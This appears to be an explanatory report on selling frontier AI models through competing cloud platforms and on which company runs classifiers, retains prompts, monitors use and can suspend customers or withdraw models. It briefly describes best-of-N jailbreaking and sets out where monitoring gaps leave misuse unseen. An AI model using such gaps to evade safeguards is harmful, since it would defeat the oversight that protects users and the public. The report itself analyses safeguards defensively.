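# Selling frontier AI models through competing clouds: what developers still control over safety

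## How frontier models reach customers through cloud platforms

A business can buy access to a frontier AI model, one of the most capable of its time, from the developer that trained it or from a cloud provider, which rents out computing and resells models on it. The three large US cloud providers each run a model platform, the service that a customer's software calls to reach a model. Amazon Web Services (AWS) has Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud has Agent Platform (formerly Vertex AI), and Microsoft has Foundry, part of its Azure cloud. Anthropic sells its Claude models on all three platforms. OpenAI has also sold its models on all three since October 2026, six months after Microsoft's exclusive rights to them ended.

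*Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* (龙, 2026) reports that sales through Amazon's and Google's clouds made up 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025, when they came to about $2.16 billion. The article draws on a confidential draft prospectus that Reuters obtained in September 2026. By Reuters' calculation, Anthropic paid the two companies about 16 cents of each of those dollars for distribution. Nearly half of Anthropic's 2025 revenue therefore came from customers who bought through another company, which may also run the filters, hold the records and control the accounts that might need to be suspended.

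### One request from a bank

Suppose a bank builds an assistant for its staff on Claude Fable 5.2 and buys the model through Bedrock. Anthropic is the developer, AWS is the cloud provider, the bank is the customer, and the employee who types a question is the end user. In this case AWS is also the host, the company that runs the model and its safeguards for this customer.

When a bank employee asks for a summary of a loan file, the bank's application adds its own instructions and the text of the file, then sends the prompt to Bedrock under the bank's AWS credentials. Bedrock checks that those credentials permit the call and that the bank's data settings permit the model. Fable models require AWS to keep prompts and answers for a time, so an account set to store nothing gets an error message when it calls one, according to AWS's *Data retention*.

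If the settings allow it, the prompt reaches the model inside what AWS calls a Model Deployment Account. The Bedrock team owns and operates one such account per developer in each AWS region. According to AWS's *Data protection*, the developer delivers its model to AWS, which copies the software into the account. The developer cannot access the account afterwards, so it cannot see Bedrock's logs or customers' prompts and answers.

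The essential part of that delivery is the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever holds them can run the model. The bank never holds the weights. It sends text to the model and gets text back.

Giving model weights to a cloud provider under contract differs from publishing them. Once weights are published, nobody can recall them (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Users can also switch off any external safeguard, and no company can monitor use centrally (*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, 2026).

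AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* defined a safety classifier in April 2026 as an algorithm that processes prompts and answers and assigns a type of harm and a level of confidence. Anthropic builds its own classifiers from Claude models and can run several at once, each designed to detect a particular harm, according to *Building safeguards for Claude*. One request may pass through two companies' classifiers. On Google's platform, Anthropic's filters ship with the model, and Google Cloud's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* describes a separate Google classifier that checks images in requests for child sexual abuse material but does not check the model's answers. AWS customers can add a further layer with configurable content filters and personal data detection.

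If nothing blocks the answer, Bedrock returns it to the bank's application, which displays it to the employee. AWS keeps a copy of the exchange within its own systems for up to 30 days, and its staff may read it.

| Party | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Developer (Anthropic) | None of the bank's prompts or answers on Bedrock | The model, the usage policy, and whether the model stays on sale |
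| Cloud provider (AWS) | The bank's account, and prompts and answers during the retention period | The classifiers it runs, the storage, the bank's access |
| Customer (the bank) | Its own prompts, answers and activity logs | The choice of model, the instructions, staff permissions, extra filters, the retention setting |
| End user (the employee) | The question and whatever the application displays | The wording of the question |

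The cloud provider's view is also limited. AWS says its operators have no technical means of reaching customer data in Mantle, the newer engine behind Bedrock, though the November 2026 version of its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* lists exceptions for particular models, including Fable. AWS holds the customer, in this case the bank, responsible for whatever end users send. When it suspects a violation, it emails the address on the account, and the bank has to find out which employee typed the prompt.

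The table would differ for another platform. Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models on Azure itself and tells customers that their prompts are not available to OpenAI. Claude on Foundry also runs on Azure, and Microsoft handles billing, but Anthropic operates the model and processes the data. A bank that moved its assistant from Bedrock to Foundry would use the same Claude model but send its prompts to Anthropic instead of Amazon.

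### Retention and zero data retention

Retention means keeping prompts and answers for a set time after the host has served the request. The safety argument for it is that a classifier looking at one request at a time will miss some attacks. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one will get past the model's defences. Classifiers may also need to compare many requests to detect espionage and data-extortion campaigns.

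Anthropic attaches extra conditions to its most capable models, which it calls Covered Models and which include the Fable models. By default, the host keeps prompts and answers for at least 30 days. Anthropic's *Covered Models* applies this rule to every platform that sells them: "These policies follow the model." Older and weaker models have less strict terms. AWS stores nothing from Claude Opus 4.8, for instance, whatever retention setting the customer chooses. For most OpenAI models on Bedrock, AWS keeps only the traffic a classifier flags.

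Zero data retention (ZDR) means that nobody stores the prompts and answers once the host has served the request, so the host cannot review them later. The traffic can still be screened as it is processed. Anthropic has offered some customers temporary ZDR on Fable models for their internal business applications, and it states that its usage policy, real-time classifiers and enforcement systems still cover all of that traffic. Microsoft has a similar arrangement for the OpenAI models it hosts. If it approves a customer for modified abuse monitoring, it does not store the customer's prompts and answers or have people review them, but its software may still examine each prompt as it arrives, and it may restrict the customer's access if it finds severe or repeated abuse.

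A customer cannot assume that zero data retention (ZDR) with one seller carries over to another. Anthropic's *Feature availability* lists ZDR on Bedrock, Agent Platform and Foundry as "subject to your agreement with the cloud provider". On Google's platform, the customer has to take several steps to get it, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*. On Bedrock, the setting applies region by region, so a bank using Frankfurt and Virginia has to turn storage off separately in each.

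### Why companies buy through a cloud

Large companies buy models through cloud providers mainly because they can use money they have already committed. They promise a provider a certain amount of spending in advance, and models bought through that provider count towards the promise. A bank with unspent AWS commitments can use them to pay for a model, and the charge appears on an invoice it already receives. In *OpenAI’s AWS, Oracle And Google Cloud Marketplace Strategy To Drive ‘Scale’*, Haranas (2026) quotes Colleen Kapase, who runs OpenAI's partnerships, as saying that the cloud providers have "committed customers with large budgets". Price explains little of the appeal, at least for OpenAI's models on Bedrock, because Amazon (2026) matched OpenAI's own rates when the GPT-5.6 models arrived there in July.

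Existing contracts also matter because a new supplier usually has to go through vendor checks and a security review, which the bank's cloud provider has already been through. OpenAI counts these internal procedures among the biggest barriers to adoption. When Microsoft announced the general release of Claude on Foundry, it said that most corporate AI projects stall on procurement, governance, networking and data rather than on the quality of the model. Both companies were selling a way around these obstacles, but InfoQ's *Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry* (2026), which is otherwise critical of the release, agrees that its practical benefit was letting customers spend committed Azure money without taking on a new vendor.

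The permissions, private network connections, encryption and activity logs that a customer already uses on AWS also apply to OpenAI's models on Bedrock. A bank's security staff, for example, can use tools they already know to decide who may call the model.

Banks are particular about where their data is. Anthropic's *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are* distinguishes where the provider stores data from where the model processes it, which buyers often confuse. An endpoint is the address to which an application sends its requests. A regional endpoint keeps both storage and processing within a chosen area, while a global endpoint sends each request to wherever there is spare capacity.

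A practitioner whom InfoQ quotes from Reddit wrote in mid-2026 that his client, "a big Dutch bank", did not allow Claude through Microsoft's Foundry. Microsoft offered only global or US processing for Claude at the time, and an endpoint in Sweden could still pass requests to machines elsewhere. The report about the bank comes from a single unnamed commenter, but InfoQ found the same processing limits in Microsoft's documentation. Another practitioner objected to Anthropic operating the product as well as to the location, and said OpenAI's models, which Microsoft runs itself, were "much easier to get approved" in German companies. Compliance departments like these push developers to let the cloud provider host their models, which means developers see less of how customers use them.

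### Six powers over safety

Control over safety can be divided into six powers: training the model to refuse, running classifiers, setting usage rules, choosing customers, monitoring use, and cutting off users or withdrawing the model. A developer can keep some of these while losing others, so it is more useful to ask about each one separately.

A model keeps its training wherever its weights are deployed. If Anthropic has trained Claude to decline requests for help with a bioweapon, the copy in AWS's deployment account has had the same training as the copy on Anthropic's own servers, without AWS having to do anything. Under AWS's guidance, the developer controls the trained model and its training data, while the customer controls its own application and the data that goes through it. The main complication is fine-tuning, in which a customer trains the model further on its own examples and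 may change how it behaves. Microsoft tests the models that customers fine-tune on Foundry for harmful responses and decides whether each one can be deployed.

The other five powers depend on who hosts the model and on the terms of the contract. A developer can ship its classifiers along with the weights, as Anthropic does with Google, but Google then operates the service that runs them.

Customers accept usage rules by contract. Google Cloud states that Anthropic's commercial terms, or another agreement with Anthropic, govern the use of Claude on its platform. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* bind customers and their users to its list of supported countries and its usage policy, which sets out what its models may be used for. AWS warns public-sector customers to read the developer's policy before building, because some restrictions on uses such as surveillance or predictive policing are absolute,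 while others apply unless the developer grants an exception. A developer can therefore set usage rules on a platform even where it cannot detect violations.

The developer and the cloud provider can share the decision about which customers get access to a model. When two OpenAI cybersecurity models went on sale on Bedrock in August 2026, Amazon limited them to eligible customers and told applicants to contact either OpenAI or their AWS account team. Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos 5.2 to approved partners, while Fable 5.2 is open to any commercial customer that accepts the retention terms.

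A contract can give a model developer monitoring rights that it cannot use on every cloud platform. Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, customers agree that Anthropic may retain and review their inputs to Covered Models and the resulting outputs, including when they use the models through a cloud provider. In August, Google Cloud was requiring customers of Fable 5 to enable sharing with Anthropic for abuse monitoring. AWS, however, does not share this content with model developers and carries out the review itself, so a safety team that read only the contract would wrongly conclude that it could examine suspicious prompts on Bedrock.

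The last power has two parts, which different companies can hold. Whoever runs the accounts can suspend a single customer, and AWS and Google both reserve the right to do so when a customer breaks the rules or fails to address a warning. The developer can still withdraw a model altogether. The Miami Herald (2026) reported that Anthropic did this in June 2026, when it shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone worldwide.

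## What changes when an exclusive cloud deal ends

Until April 2026, a company that wanted to call OpenAI's models from its own software could buy access from OpenAI or Microsoft, and either way the models ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud. OpenAI had only one cloud provider to agree safeguards with. It has since made sales agreements with Amazon and Google too, so it has to settle the same questions about hosting, monitoring and suspension with each of them.

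### What Microsoft's exclusive rights covered

Microsoft and OpenAI have worked together since 2019. By August 2023, Microsoft had exclusive access to OpenAI's GPT models, according to The Decoder's *Google expands cloud AI offering with Meta, Anthropic and PaLM update* (2023). The two companies signed a new agreement in October 2025. According to Microsoft's summary (2025), Azure would remain the only cloud for OpenAI's application programming interface (API), through which customers' software sends requests to a model. Azure would keep this exclusivity until an independent panel of experts verified that OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI could offer products without an API on any cloud, and could give US national security customers API access on whichever cloud they used.

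In a joint statement with OpenAI on February 27, 2026, Microsoft (2026) described the exclusive right as covering "stateless" APIs. A request is stateless when it contains everything the model needs to answer and the service carries nothing over to the next request. If the bank employee in the earlier example asks a second question about the loan file, the bank's application has to send the file and the first exchange again. A stateful service keeps the files, conversation and task progress between requests. Statelessness doesn't determine retention, so a host can serve stateless requests and still keep copies for 30 days to look for misuse.

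### Amazon's investment and the agent runtime

Microsoft issued that statement because OpenAI and Amazon had announced a partnership the same day. The partnership centred on stateful services, which Microsoft's exclusive right did not cover. OpenAI agreed to build a "Stateful Runtime Environment" with AWS, sell it through Bedrock, and use two gigawatts of computing capacity on Trainium, Amazon's AI chip (OpenAI, 2026). The two companies would also develop customised models for Amazon's consumer applications.

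The runtime is for AI agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps and use other software. OpenAI's *Introducing the Stateful Runtime Environment for Agents in Amazon Bedrock* (2026) says that agents reason well but that companies struggle to run multi-step work reliably across real tools and systems. According to Amazon, each agent in Bedrock Managed Agents, which went into preview in April, has a memory that lasts across sessions and an identity that determines what it may do, and the service logs every action. These logs could help an investigator, because a series of actions can reveal an attack that no single prompt would. However, the agent runs inside the customer's AWS environment, so OpenAI would need an agreement with AWS or the customer to see the logs.

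AWS also became the only outside cloud provider allowed to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for building and managing teams of agents. Microsoft added in its statement that Frontier would stay on Azure and that any stateless API calls resulting from the Amazon partnership would run there too. AWS would therefore be selling a product that ran on a competitor's machines, and a customer could not have told from the invoice where its data went. A stateful agent still has to call the model repeatedly, and Microsoft did not say whether each of those calls counted as stateless.

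Amazon committed $50 billion to OpenAI as part of the deal, $15 billion first and $35 billion once certain conditions were met. According to a GeekWire analysis summarised in *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS*, OpenAI would also receive the second payment if it went public before 2029, but would lose that payment if the cloud partnership ended.

### The April 2026 amendment

The distinction between stateless and stateful services mattered for only two months. On April 27, Microsoft (2026) announced an amended agreement that lets OpenAI sell all its products on any cloud. Microsoft gave up exclusivity and in exchange no longer pays OpenAI a share of revenue on the OpenAI products it resells, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026). OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue until 2030, but only up to a total cap.

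Under the February terms, Bedrock could not have hosted an ordinary API call to a GPT model, but the day after the amendment it could. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an analyst firm, understated this change when it argued that the amendment officially approved what was already happening, since OpenAI had deals with both AWS and Google. The Google deal, from summer 2025, was for computing power to run OpenAI's own services.

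Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. Microsoft also remains a major shareholder, with a stake it put at roughly 27 percent in October 2025. Azure gets OpenAI's products before other clouds, unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to support the necessary capabilities".

The wording of that exception could matter for safety. Suppose OpenAI wanted every host of a new model to keep prompts for 30 days, and Microsoft could do so but refused. Under a literal reading, the exception would not apply because Microsoft could have supported the requirement, so OpenAI would still have to launch the model on Azure first. Directions on Microsoft paraphrases the exception as covering cases where Microsoft is "unable or unwilling", which would free OpenAI to launch elsewhere. It is also unclear whether a safeguard counts as a "capability".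 Both companies published only a summary, so assessing OpenAI's position would require the clause in the contract itself.

OpenAI announced a limited preview of its models on AWS on April 28 (OpenAI, 2026) and made them generally available there about a month later. It then arranged for Oracle's customers to spend their existing cloud credits on its models (OpenAI, 2026), and in October it announced that the models were coming to Google Cloud.

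| Date in 2026 | Cloud | What went on offer | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 28 | Amazon Bedrock | OpenAI's latest models, its coding agent Codex, and Managed Agents | Limited preview |
| June | Amazon Bedrock | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and Codex | General availability |
| June 10 | Oracle Cloud | OpenAI's models and Codex, paid for with Oracle credits | Announced for the following weeks |
| July 9 | Amazon Bedrock | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | General availability |
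| September 8 | Amazon Bedrock | GPT-6 Astra | General availability |
| October 21 | Google Cloud | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Private preview |

Google's offer was much narrower than Amazon's. Only invited customers could join the preview, and they could use it for development and internal testing but not in production (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Frontier Models Join Google Cloud’s Model Garden in Limited Preview*, 2026). A bank could test its assistant there but not give it to staff. *Google opens its cloud to rival OpenAI* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that Google still planned to add zero data retention and Confidential Compute, which protects data while a chip is processing it. The safety terms of the Google version may therefore change before its general release.

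### Claude and Gemini on other companies' clouds

Anthropic never depended on a single cloud in this way. Google announced in August 2023 that it would offer Claude 2 (Data Center Knowledge, *Google To Add AI Models From Meta, Anthropic to Its Cloud Platform*, 2023), and Anthropic earned revenue through both Amazon's and Google's clouds that year. Claude reached general release on Microsoft's Foundry in 2026. Anthropic had therefore sold through competing clouds for more than two and a half years before OpenAI could.

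Its terms with Google have changed a lot in that time. The terms that Anthropic (2024) published for Claude on Google's platform required customers to follow Anthropic's usage policy, which Anthropic could update. To check compliance, Anthropic received usage data, such as the volume of a customer's requests, but none of the content. By August 2026, Google required customers of Fable 5 to share content with Anthropic for abuse monitoring. In October, Google also made a version of Claude managed by Anthropic generally available, alongside the one Google manages, according to Morange in *What Google Cloud announced in AI this month*.

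Google sells its Gemini models on at least one rival cloud. Oracle's *Generative AI Service Partners* lists Gemini as a managed service and describes Oracle as the first large cloud provider other than Google to offer it. AWS and Microsoft do not appear to sell it. Morange wrote in October that Google Cloud was the only cloud provider of its size with "all three leading closed source LLMs", by which she evidently meant Gemini, Claude and OpenAI's models. AWS and Microsoft both sell the other two, so Google's claim would be false if either also sold Gemini.

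Google also offers Gemini through Google Distributed Cloud, which can run in a customer's own data centre (Sambi, 2026, *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud*). For most customers, though, Google trains Gemini, hosts it and controls the accounts. It can change a safeguard on its own platform without negotiating with anyone, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic can do on another company's cloud.

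### Contract terms that bear on safety

The first thing to check in one of these contracts is who may host the model and on whose machines. The February arrangement for Frontier shows why a right to sell does not settle either question. The contract should also specify whether the cloud provider receives a copy of the weights, where it may keep them, and what it must do with them when the agreement ends.

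The right to modify a model matters as much, because further training can weaken the model's refusals. In October 2025, Microsoft listed the rights it retained, including rights to model weights and to the code for running and fine-tuning models. The April statement continued the licence without repeating that list. Amazon and OpenAI are jointly developing customised models. In each case, the contract should determine who tests a modified version before customers can use it and whether the developer can block its release.

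A cloud partner may also have rights to models that the developer has not released. Microsoft's rights under the October 2025 agreement covered OpenAI's confidential research, which the summary defined to include models meant only for internal use. Those rights were to last until the expert panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. The summary did not state whether Microsoft could offer such models to customers. If it could, OpenAI's decision to withhold a model for safety reasons might not keep it off the market.

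Resale terms determine how many companies stand between the developer and the end user. The contract should cover whether the cloud provider can appoint further resellers and whether they must pass on the developer's usage policy. It should also cover limits on who can use particular models. When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Google Cloud offered it only to a select group of customers (Gerstenhaber, *Claude Mythos Preview*, 2026). OpenAI's cybersecurity models on Bedrock have similar limits.

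The public summaries give the least detail on safeguards. Microsoft's October 2025 statement mentions "appropriate safety guardrails" once, as a condition on its rights to models developed after AGI. Its two statements from 2026 set out no duty to run classifiers, keep records or report misuse. The contracts may well contain such duties, but outsiders cannot conclude from these announcements that OpenAI secured them. A useful clause would name the safeguards, make one company responsible for running each, and set a deadline for installing updates.

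Contracts need separate terms for suspending customers and suspending models. A developer that sees signs of misuse on its own service may want a cloud provider to suspend the same customer, so the contract should state whether the provider has to act and how quickly. The terms for models should state whether the developer can order every host to stop serving one. Anthropic's worldwide shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 is evidence that a developer can get a model withdrawn everywhere in practice. It is unclear from Microsoft's published terms with OpenAI whether OpenAI could do the same on Azure while the licence runs.

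### Whether customers shop for the loosest terms

One argument against selling a model through several clouds is that customers can pick whichever seller monitors them least. Cloud providers that want those customers would then have a reason to monitor less, and developers would come under pressure to let them. Showing that this happens would require evidence that sellers apply different safety terms to the same model, that customers choose between sellers because of the difference, and that misuse rises or safeguards weaken as a result.

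A bank's Fable prompts stay with AWS if it uses Bedrock but go to Anthropic if it uses Foundry. Cloud providers advertise this difference. When GPT-6 Astra arrived on Bedrock, one of the three points at the top of Amazon's announcement was that customers did not have to share data with OpenAI. This protects customers' privacy, but it also removes one way for OpenAI to notice misuse.

Some anecdotal evidence suggests that customers choose on this basis, such as the practitioner's account in InfoQ of German companies preferring models that Microsoft runs. Those companies were worried about confidentiality and showed no sign of wanting to misuse the models. Their preferences can still affect safety, because a cloud provider that reduces monitoring to win cautious banks may also reduce it for an attacker who has obtained a business account.

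The evidence of harm is much weaker. The companies' announcements contain no figures on customers switching clouds to escape monitoring or on how misuse rates compare across clouds. The closest thing to a weakened safeguard is Anthropic's decision to offer some customers temporary zero data retention on Fable models, which suggests that customers who object to retention can get exceptions. But Anthropic made that concession itself, and a developer selling only its own service could face the same demand.

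Customers had a choice even when Azure was the only cloud for OpenAI's API. They could buy from either OpenAI or Microsoft, and Microsoft's modified abuse monitoring let approved customers avoid storage and human review. Customers can also switch developers without leaving their cloud. On Bedrock, a company that dislikes the 30-day rule for Fable can call an OpenAI model instead, and for most of those AWS keeps only flagged traffic. Google also makes switching cheaper. Pogorelec reported that its savings plans cut prices across different developers' models in return for a monthly spending commitment. A developer with unusually strict rules therefore risks losing business to other developers on the same platform, however many clouds sell its own models.

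Common minimum terms reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. Anthropic's retention rule for Covered Models applies on every platform, so a customer can't avoid it by switching clouds, but the customer can still choose which company reads the retained prompts.

### Whether a developer can refuse a cloud provider

The opposing argument is that having several sellers strengthens the developer. If OpenAI can reach customers through Amazon and Google, it can refuse to supply a cloud provider that will not run its safeguards, and that provider would lose sales to its competitors. Under an exclusive deal, refusing would have meant losing OpenAI's only outside seller.

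The best evidence would be a case in which a developer withheld a model from one cloud over safeguards while selling it on others, and the provider then gave way. The public record of these agreements contains no such case, but there is evidence that cloud providers have accepted conditions they might have preferred to avoid. AWS retains Fable traffic because Anthropic requires it. Google went from passing on no content in 2024 to requiring customers of Fable 5 to share it.

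These changes are consistent with the argument, but they may have other causes. Anthropic attached the conditions to its most capable models, which every cloud provider wants to offer, so it might have secured those conditions even with a single seller. The providers may also have wanted the safeguards, since they too would suffer if a customer used their platform for a serious attack. AWS agreed to keep the records but does its own review, which suggests that Anthropic could insist on retention more easily than on access.

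The developers also depend on these companies for computing. Anthropic owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all resell Claude, at least $269 billion for the computing it needs to train and run the model, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*. That is more than 16 times Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Google has further leverage because it can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, as Rijo (2026) reported from the same filing in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. Pulling a model from a large cloud would reduce the revenue on which that funding may depend.

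OpenAI is in a similar position. In its October 2025 agreement with Microsoft, it committed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. If it ended its cloud partnership with Amazon, it would lose whatever part of the $35 billion Amazon had not yet paid. In a dispute over one safeguard, OpenAI could instead withhold a single model and keep the partnership. Whether that would breach its obligations to Amazon depends on contract terms that neither company has announced.

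A developer could still refuse. A cloud provider would also lose by driving away a developer that owes it tens of billions of dollars, and all three providers now sell enough competing models to know that customers can leave. But the evidence so far supports only the narrower claim that a developer can attach conditions to a new and sought-after model before a cloud provider starts selling it. Once thousands of businesses use a model, withdrawing it because one provider has failed to maintain its safeguards would be much harder.

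OpenAI has less room to refuse Microsoft than to refuse Amazon or Google, which sell its models under recent agreements. Google's offering was still in preview in October. Microsoft has a licence until 2032 and the right to receive products first, so whether OpenAI can insist that Microsoft adopt a new safeguard depends on what the licence already requires.

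## Choosing who runs the model

The choice of host limits every later decision about rules, monitoring and enforcement, because the host installs the safeguards and sees how well they work on real traffic.

The developer can host the model while a cloud provider handles sign-in and billing, or the cloud provider can run the model, either in its own data centres or in the customer's. AWS sells Claude in all three ways, so a customer who has bought "Claude on AWS" still has to find out which company receives its prompts.

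### Claude run by Anthropic and sold by a cloud

Customers of Claude Platform on AWS sign in with AWS credentials, find their activity in AWS's logs and pay through their AWS bill. But Anthropic operates the service and processes the data outside AWS's boundary, according to Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS*. The boundary means the systems that AWS runs and covers with its own security commitments.

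In October 2026, Google Cloud released an Anthropic-managed version of Claude that gives customers "direct access to Anthropic's platform", as Gerstenhaber put it in *Expanding Claude availability and deployment choice on Google Cloud*. It differs from the AWS product in that the model runs on Google's machines, according to Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud*. Even so, Google Cloud promises "in-boundary data processing" only for the version it manages itself. An automatically generated news item, 金融界's *谷歌云开放Anthropic托管Claude部署选项，企业可在模型发布首日使用最新版* (2026), names Anthropic as the data processor for the Anthropic-managed version, meaning the company that handles personal data on a customer's behalf.

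Microsoft's Foundry offers two hosting options for Claude, and Anthropic operates both. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* calls them "Hosted on Azure" and "Hosted on Anthropic". When a model is available both ways, Azure hosting is the default, but only some Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models run on Azure. The Fable and Mythos models, which carry Anthropic's strictest rules, run only on Anthropic's infrastructure, so a Foundry customer's prompts to Fable 5.2 leave Azure.

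Under the Azure option, any prompts and answers that Anthropic retains stay on Azure, including those its safety systems flag for Anthropic staff to review. Classifier scores, identifiers and billing data go to Anthropic's systems elsewhere. Customers had less clear information earlier in the year. When one asked on Microsoft's support forum what Anthropic retained, a Microsoft moderator replied that no single document fully described it (Meyer (2026), in *Clarification Need*). In July, InfoQ reported from Microsoft's documentation that flagged content could leave Azure even under the Azure option. A compliance team that rejected Claude for that reason has reason to check the current terms.

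Anthropic gives customers a reason to choose the versions of Claude that it runs itself. New features reach Claude Platform on AWS on the same day as Anthropic's own service, while the Bedrock version lacks some of Anthropic's tools, including code execution and web search. Whether or not Anthropic intends it, this gap draws some customers to the services where the company keeps the most control over safety.

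### Models run by the cloud provider

Claude on Bedrock is the clearest case of a developer letting a cloud provider run its model. Anthropic's staff have no access to the infrastructure that runs the model, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)*. AWS sets the criteria for access to each Claude model, limits how many requests a customer can send and decides how to handle the data.

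Customers start with a quota of 2 million input tokens a minute and need Anthropic's approval to raise it above 5 million. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. This requirement may help Anthropic manage capacity, but it is a poor check on misuse, since someone looking for help with a cyberattack could send thousands of prompts without coming near the limit.

Google runs the Google-managed version of Claude in much the same way. It also sets each model's retirement date, which can differ from Anthropic's, according to Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)*. An older model with weaker safeguards could therefore stay in use on Google Cloud after Anthropic retires it on its own service. Foundry, by contrast, follows Anthropic's schedule.

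Google also does some of the enforcement for Anthropic. Google Cloud uses its abuse monitoring systems to check that customers follow Anthropic's terms. For Fable and Mythos models, authorised Google employees may assess prompts that those systems flag, so they may be the first people to decide whether a prompt broke Anthropic's rules.

OpenAI relies on its partners to run its models in both of its established cloud channels. Microsoft runs them on Azure, and AWS runs the Bedrock versions on its own infrastructure. It is less clear who will run them on Google Cloud. In October, OpenAI promised Google Cloud customers that they would get Google's access controls and data governance. This suggests that Google will host the models, but it does not show who will run the classifiers.

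### Claude in the customer's own data centre

Some organisations are not allowed to send certain data to an outside data centre. Until December 2026, they could not use Claude for that data. AWS and Anthropic then began offering Claude through AWS AI Factories, a service that AWS had launched a year earlier for governments and regulated industries.

The customer provides the building space and power, while AWS installs the AI chips, networking and storage and runs them to the same standards as its own data centres. The bank from the earlier example would still call Claude through Bedrock, but the model would run on machines in the bank's own building, according to Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026). Amazon names Akbank, a Turkish bank, and Petrobras, Brazil's state-controlled oil company, among the organisations looking to use this arrangement.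 Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models are also becoming available through AI Factories.

Running a model in an AI Factory is very different from downloading one with published weights, because AWS still operates the machines. This is the best safety argument for the service. Сизов (2026), in *AWS вперше робить Anthropic Claude доступним локально*, points out that companies increasingly run open models on their own hardware, where they need not trust an AI developer with their data. If a company would otherwise have done that, moving it to an AI Factory puts a cloud provider in charge of the model.

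The argument against running models in AI Factories on customers' premises is that the developer can see very little of what happens there. Wheatley (2026), in *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments*, described workloads in these factories as inaccessible to both AWS and Anthropic. A factory can also serve more than one organisation, and the customer chooses which ones to let in. Amazon's examples are government agencies in a national AI programme and research institutions in a regulated industry.

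Wheatley reported that Fable would be available through AI Factories in a limited number of regions. Anthropic's retention and review rules for Covered Models apply on every platform, but it is hard to see how they could apply to a system whose contents neither company can reach. AWS may have made an exception for Fable, as it has on ordinary Bedrock, or Anthropic may have agreed to different terms. Neither company explains this in its public description of AI Factories, so a safety team should not assume that the usual rules apply until it has seen the contract.

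### Who controls what

The table compares eight services. "Not public" means the answer isn't in the companies' published documents. Some entries for the services Anthropic runs are inferences from its role as operator, since an operator can install filters and refuse requests.

| Service | Who holds the weights | Who runs the classifiers | Who can read prompts | Who can change safeguards | Who can cut off a customer |
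|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude in Foundry | Anthropic, on Azure machines for some models | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic or Microsoft |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic or AWS |
| Claude on Google Cloud, Anthropic managed | Anthropic, on Google's machines | Anthropic; any role for Google not public | Anthropic; any access for Google not public | Anthropic | Anthropic or Google |
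| Claude on Google Cloud, Google managed | Google | Google, using Anthropic's filters and its own | Google, and Anthropic for Fable 5 | Google installs them; Anthropic supplies its own filters | Google |
| Claude on Bedrock | AWS | AWS | AWS for Fable; never Anthropic | AWS; Anthropic's say not public | AWS |
| OpenAI models on Azure | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft, not OpenAI | Microsoft; OpenAI's say not public | Microsoft |
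| OpenAI models on Bedrock | AWS | AWS | AWS for flagged traffic, not OpenAI | AWS; OpenAI's say not public | AWS |
| Claude in AI Factories | AWS, in the customer's building | Not public | Neither company, by Wheatley's account; terms for Fable not public | Not public | Not public |

When a cloud provider hosts a model, the developer usually loses several of these powers together. But the content sharing that Google requires for Fable 5 shows that a developer can still negotiate to see what users do.

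The column on changing safeguards leaves out a practical difficulty. Anthropic can write a better filter on its own, but it cannot deploy it to customers on Google Cloud or Bedrock. It also needs examples of misuse to write a good one. If the host sees the attacks and the developer doesn't, the developer has to improve the filter using attacks on its own service, which may differ from those on the cloud.

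The column on cutting off customers does not cover what one company can ask another to do. Anthropic may have a contractual right to demand that AWS suspend a Bedrock customer. But it would first have to identify the customer, and AWS holds the prompts and account details.

### Agents running on the cloud's permissions

An agent needs a harness, which is developers' term for the software around the model. The harness sends the task to the model, carries out the actions the model specifies, keeps track of progress and recovers from errors. AWS compares the model to a brain and the harness to a body in *AgentCore harness in now generally available* (2026). For an agent, a safety team has to ask who runs the harness as well as who runs the model.

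Bedrock Managed Agents combines OpenAI's models with the harness that OpenAI built for Codex, its coding agent, and runs both on AWS's machines, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Managed Agents, powered by OpenAI (Preview)*. The service was still in public preview when OpenAI (2026) described it on December 1.

Suppose the bank has such an agent check a loan application for missing documents. The harness sends the task to the OpenAI model on Bedrock, and the model returns a request to open the applicant's folder. The harness requests the folder using the agent's own AWS identity, and AWS checks whether the bank has given that identity permission to open the folder. If so, the harness adds the contents to the next prompt, and the model selects the next action. The agent's log records each action.

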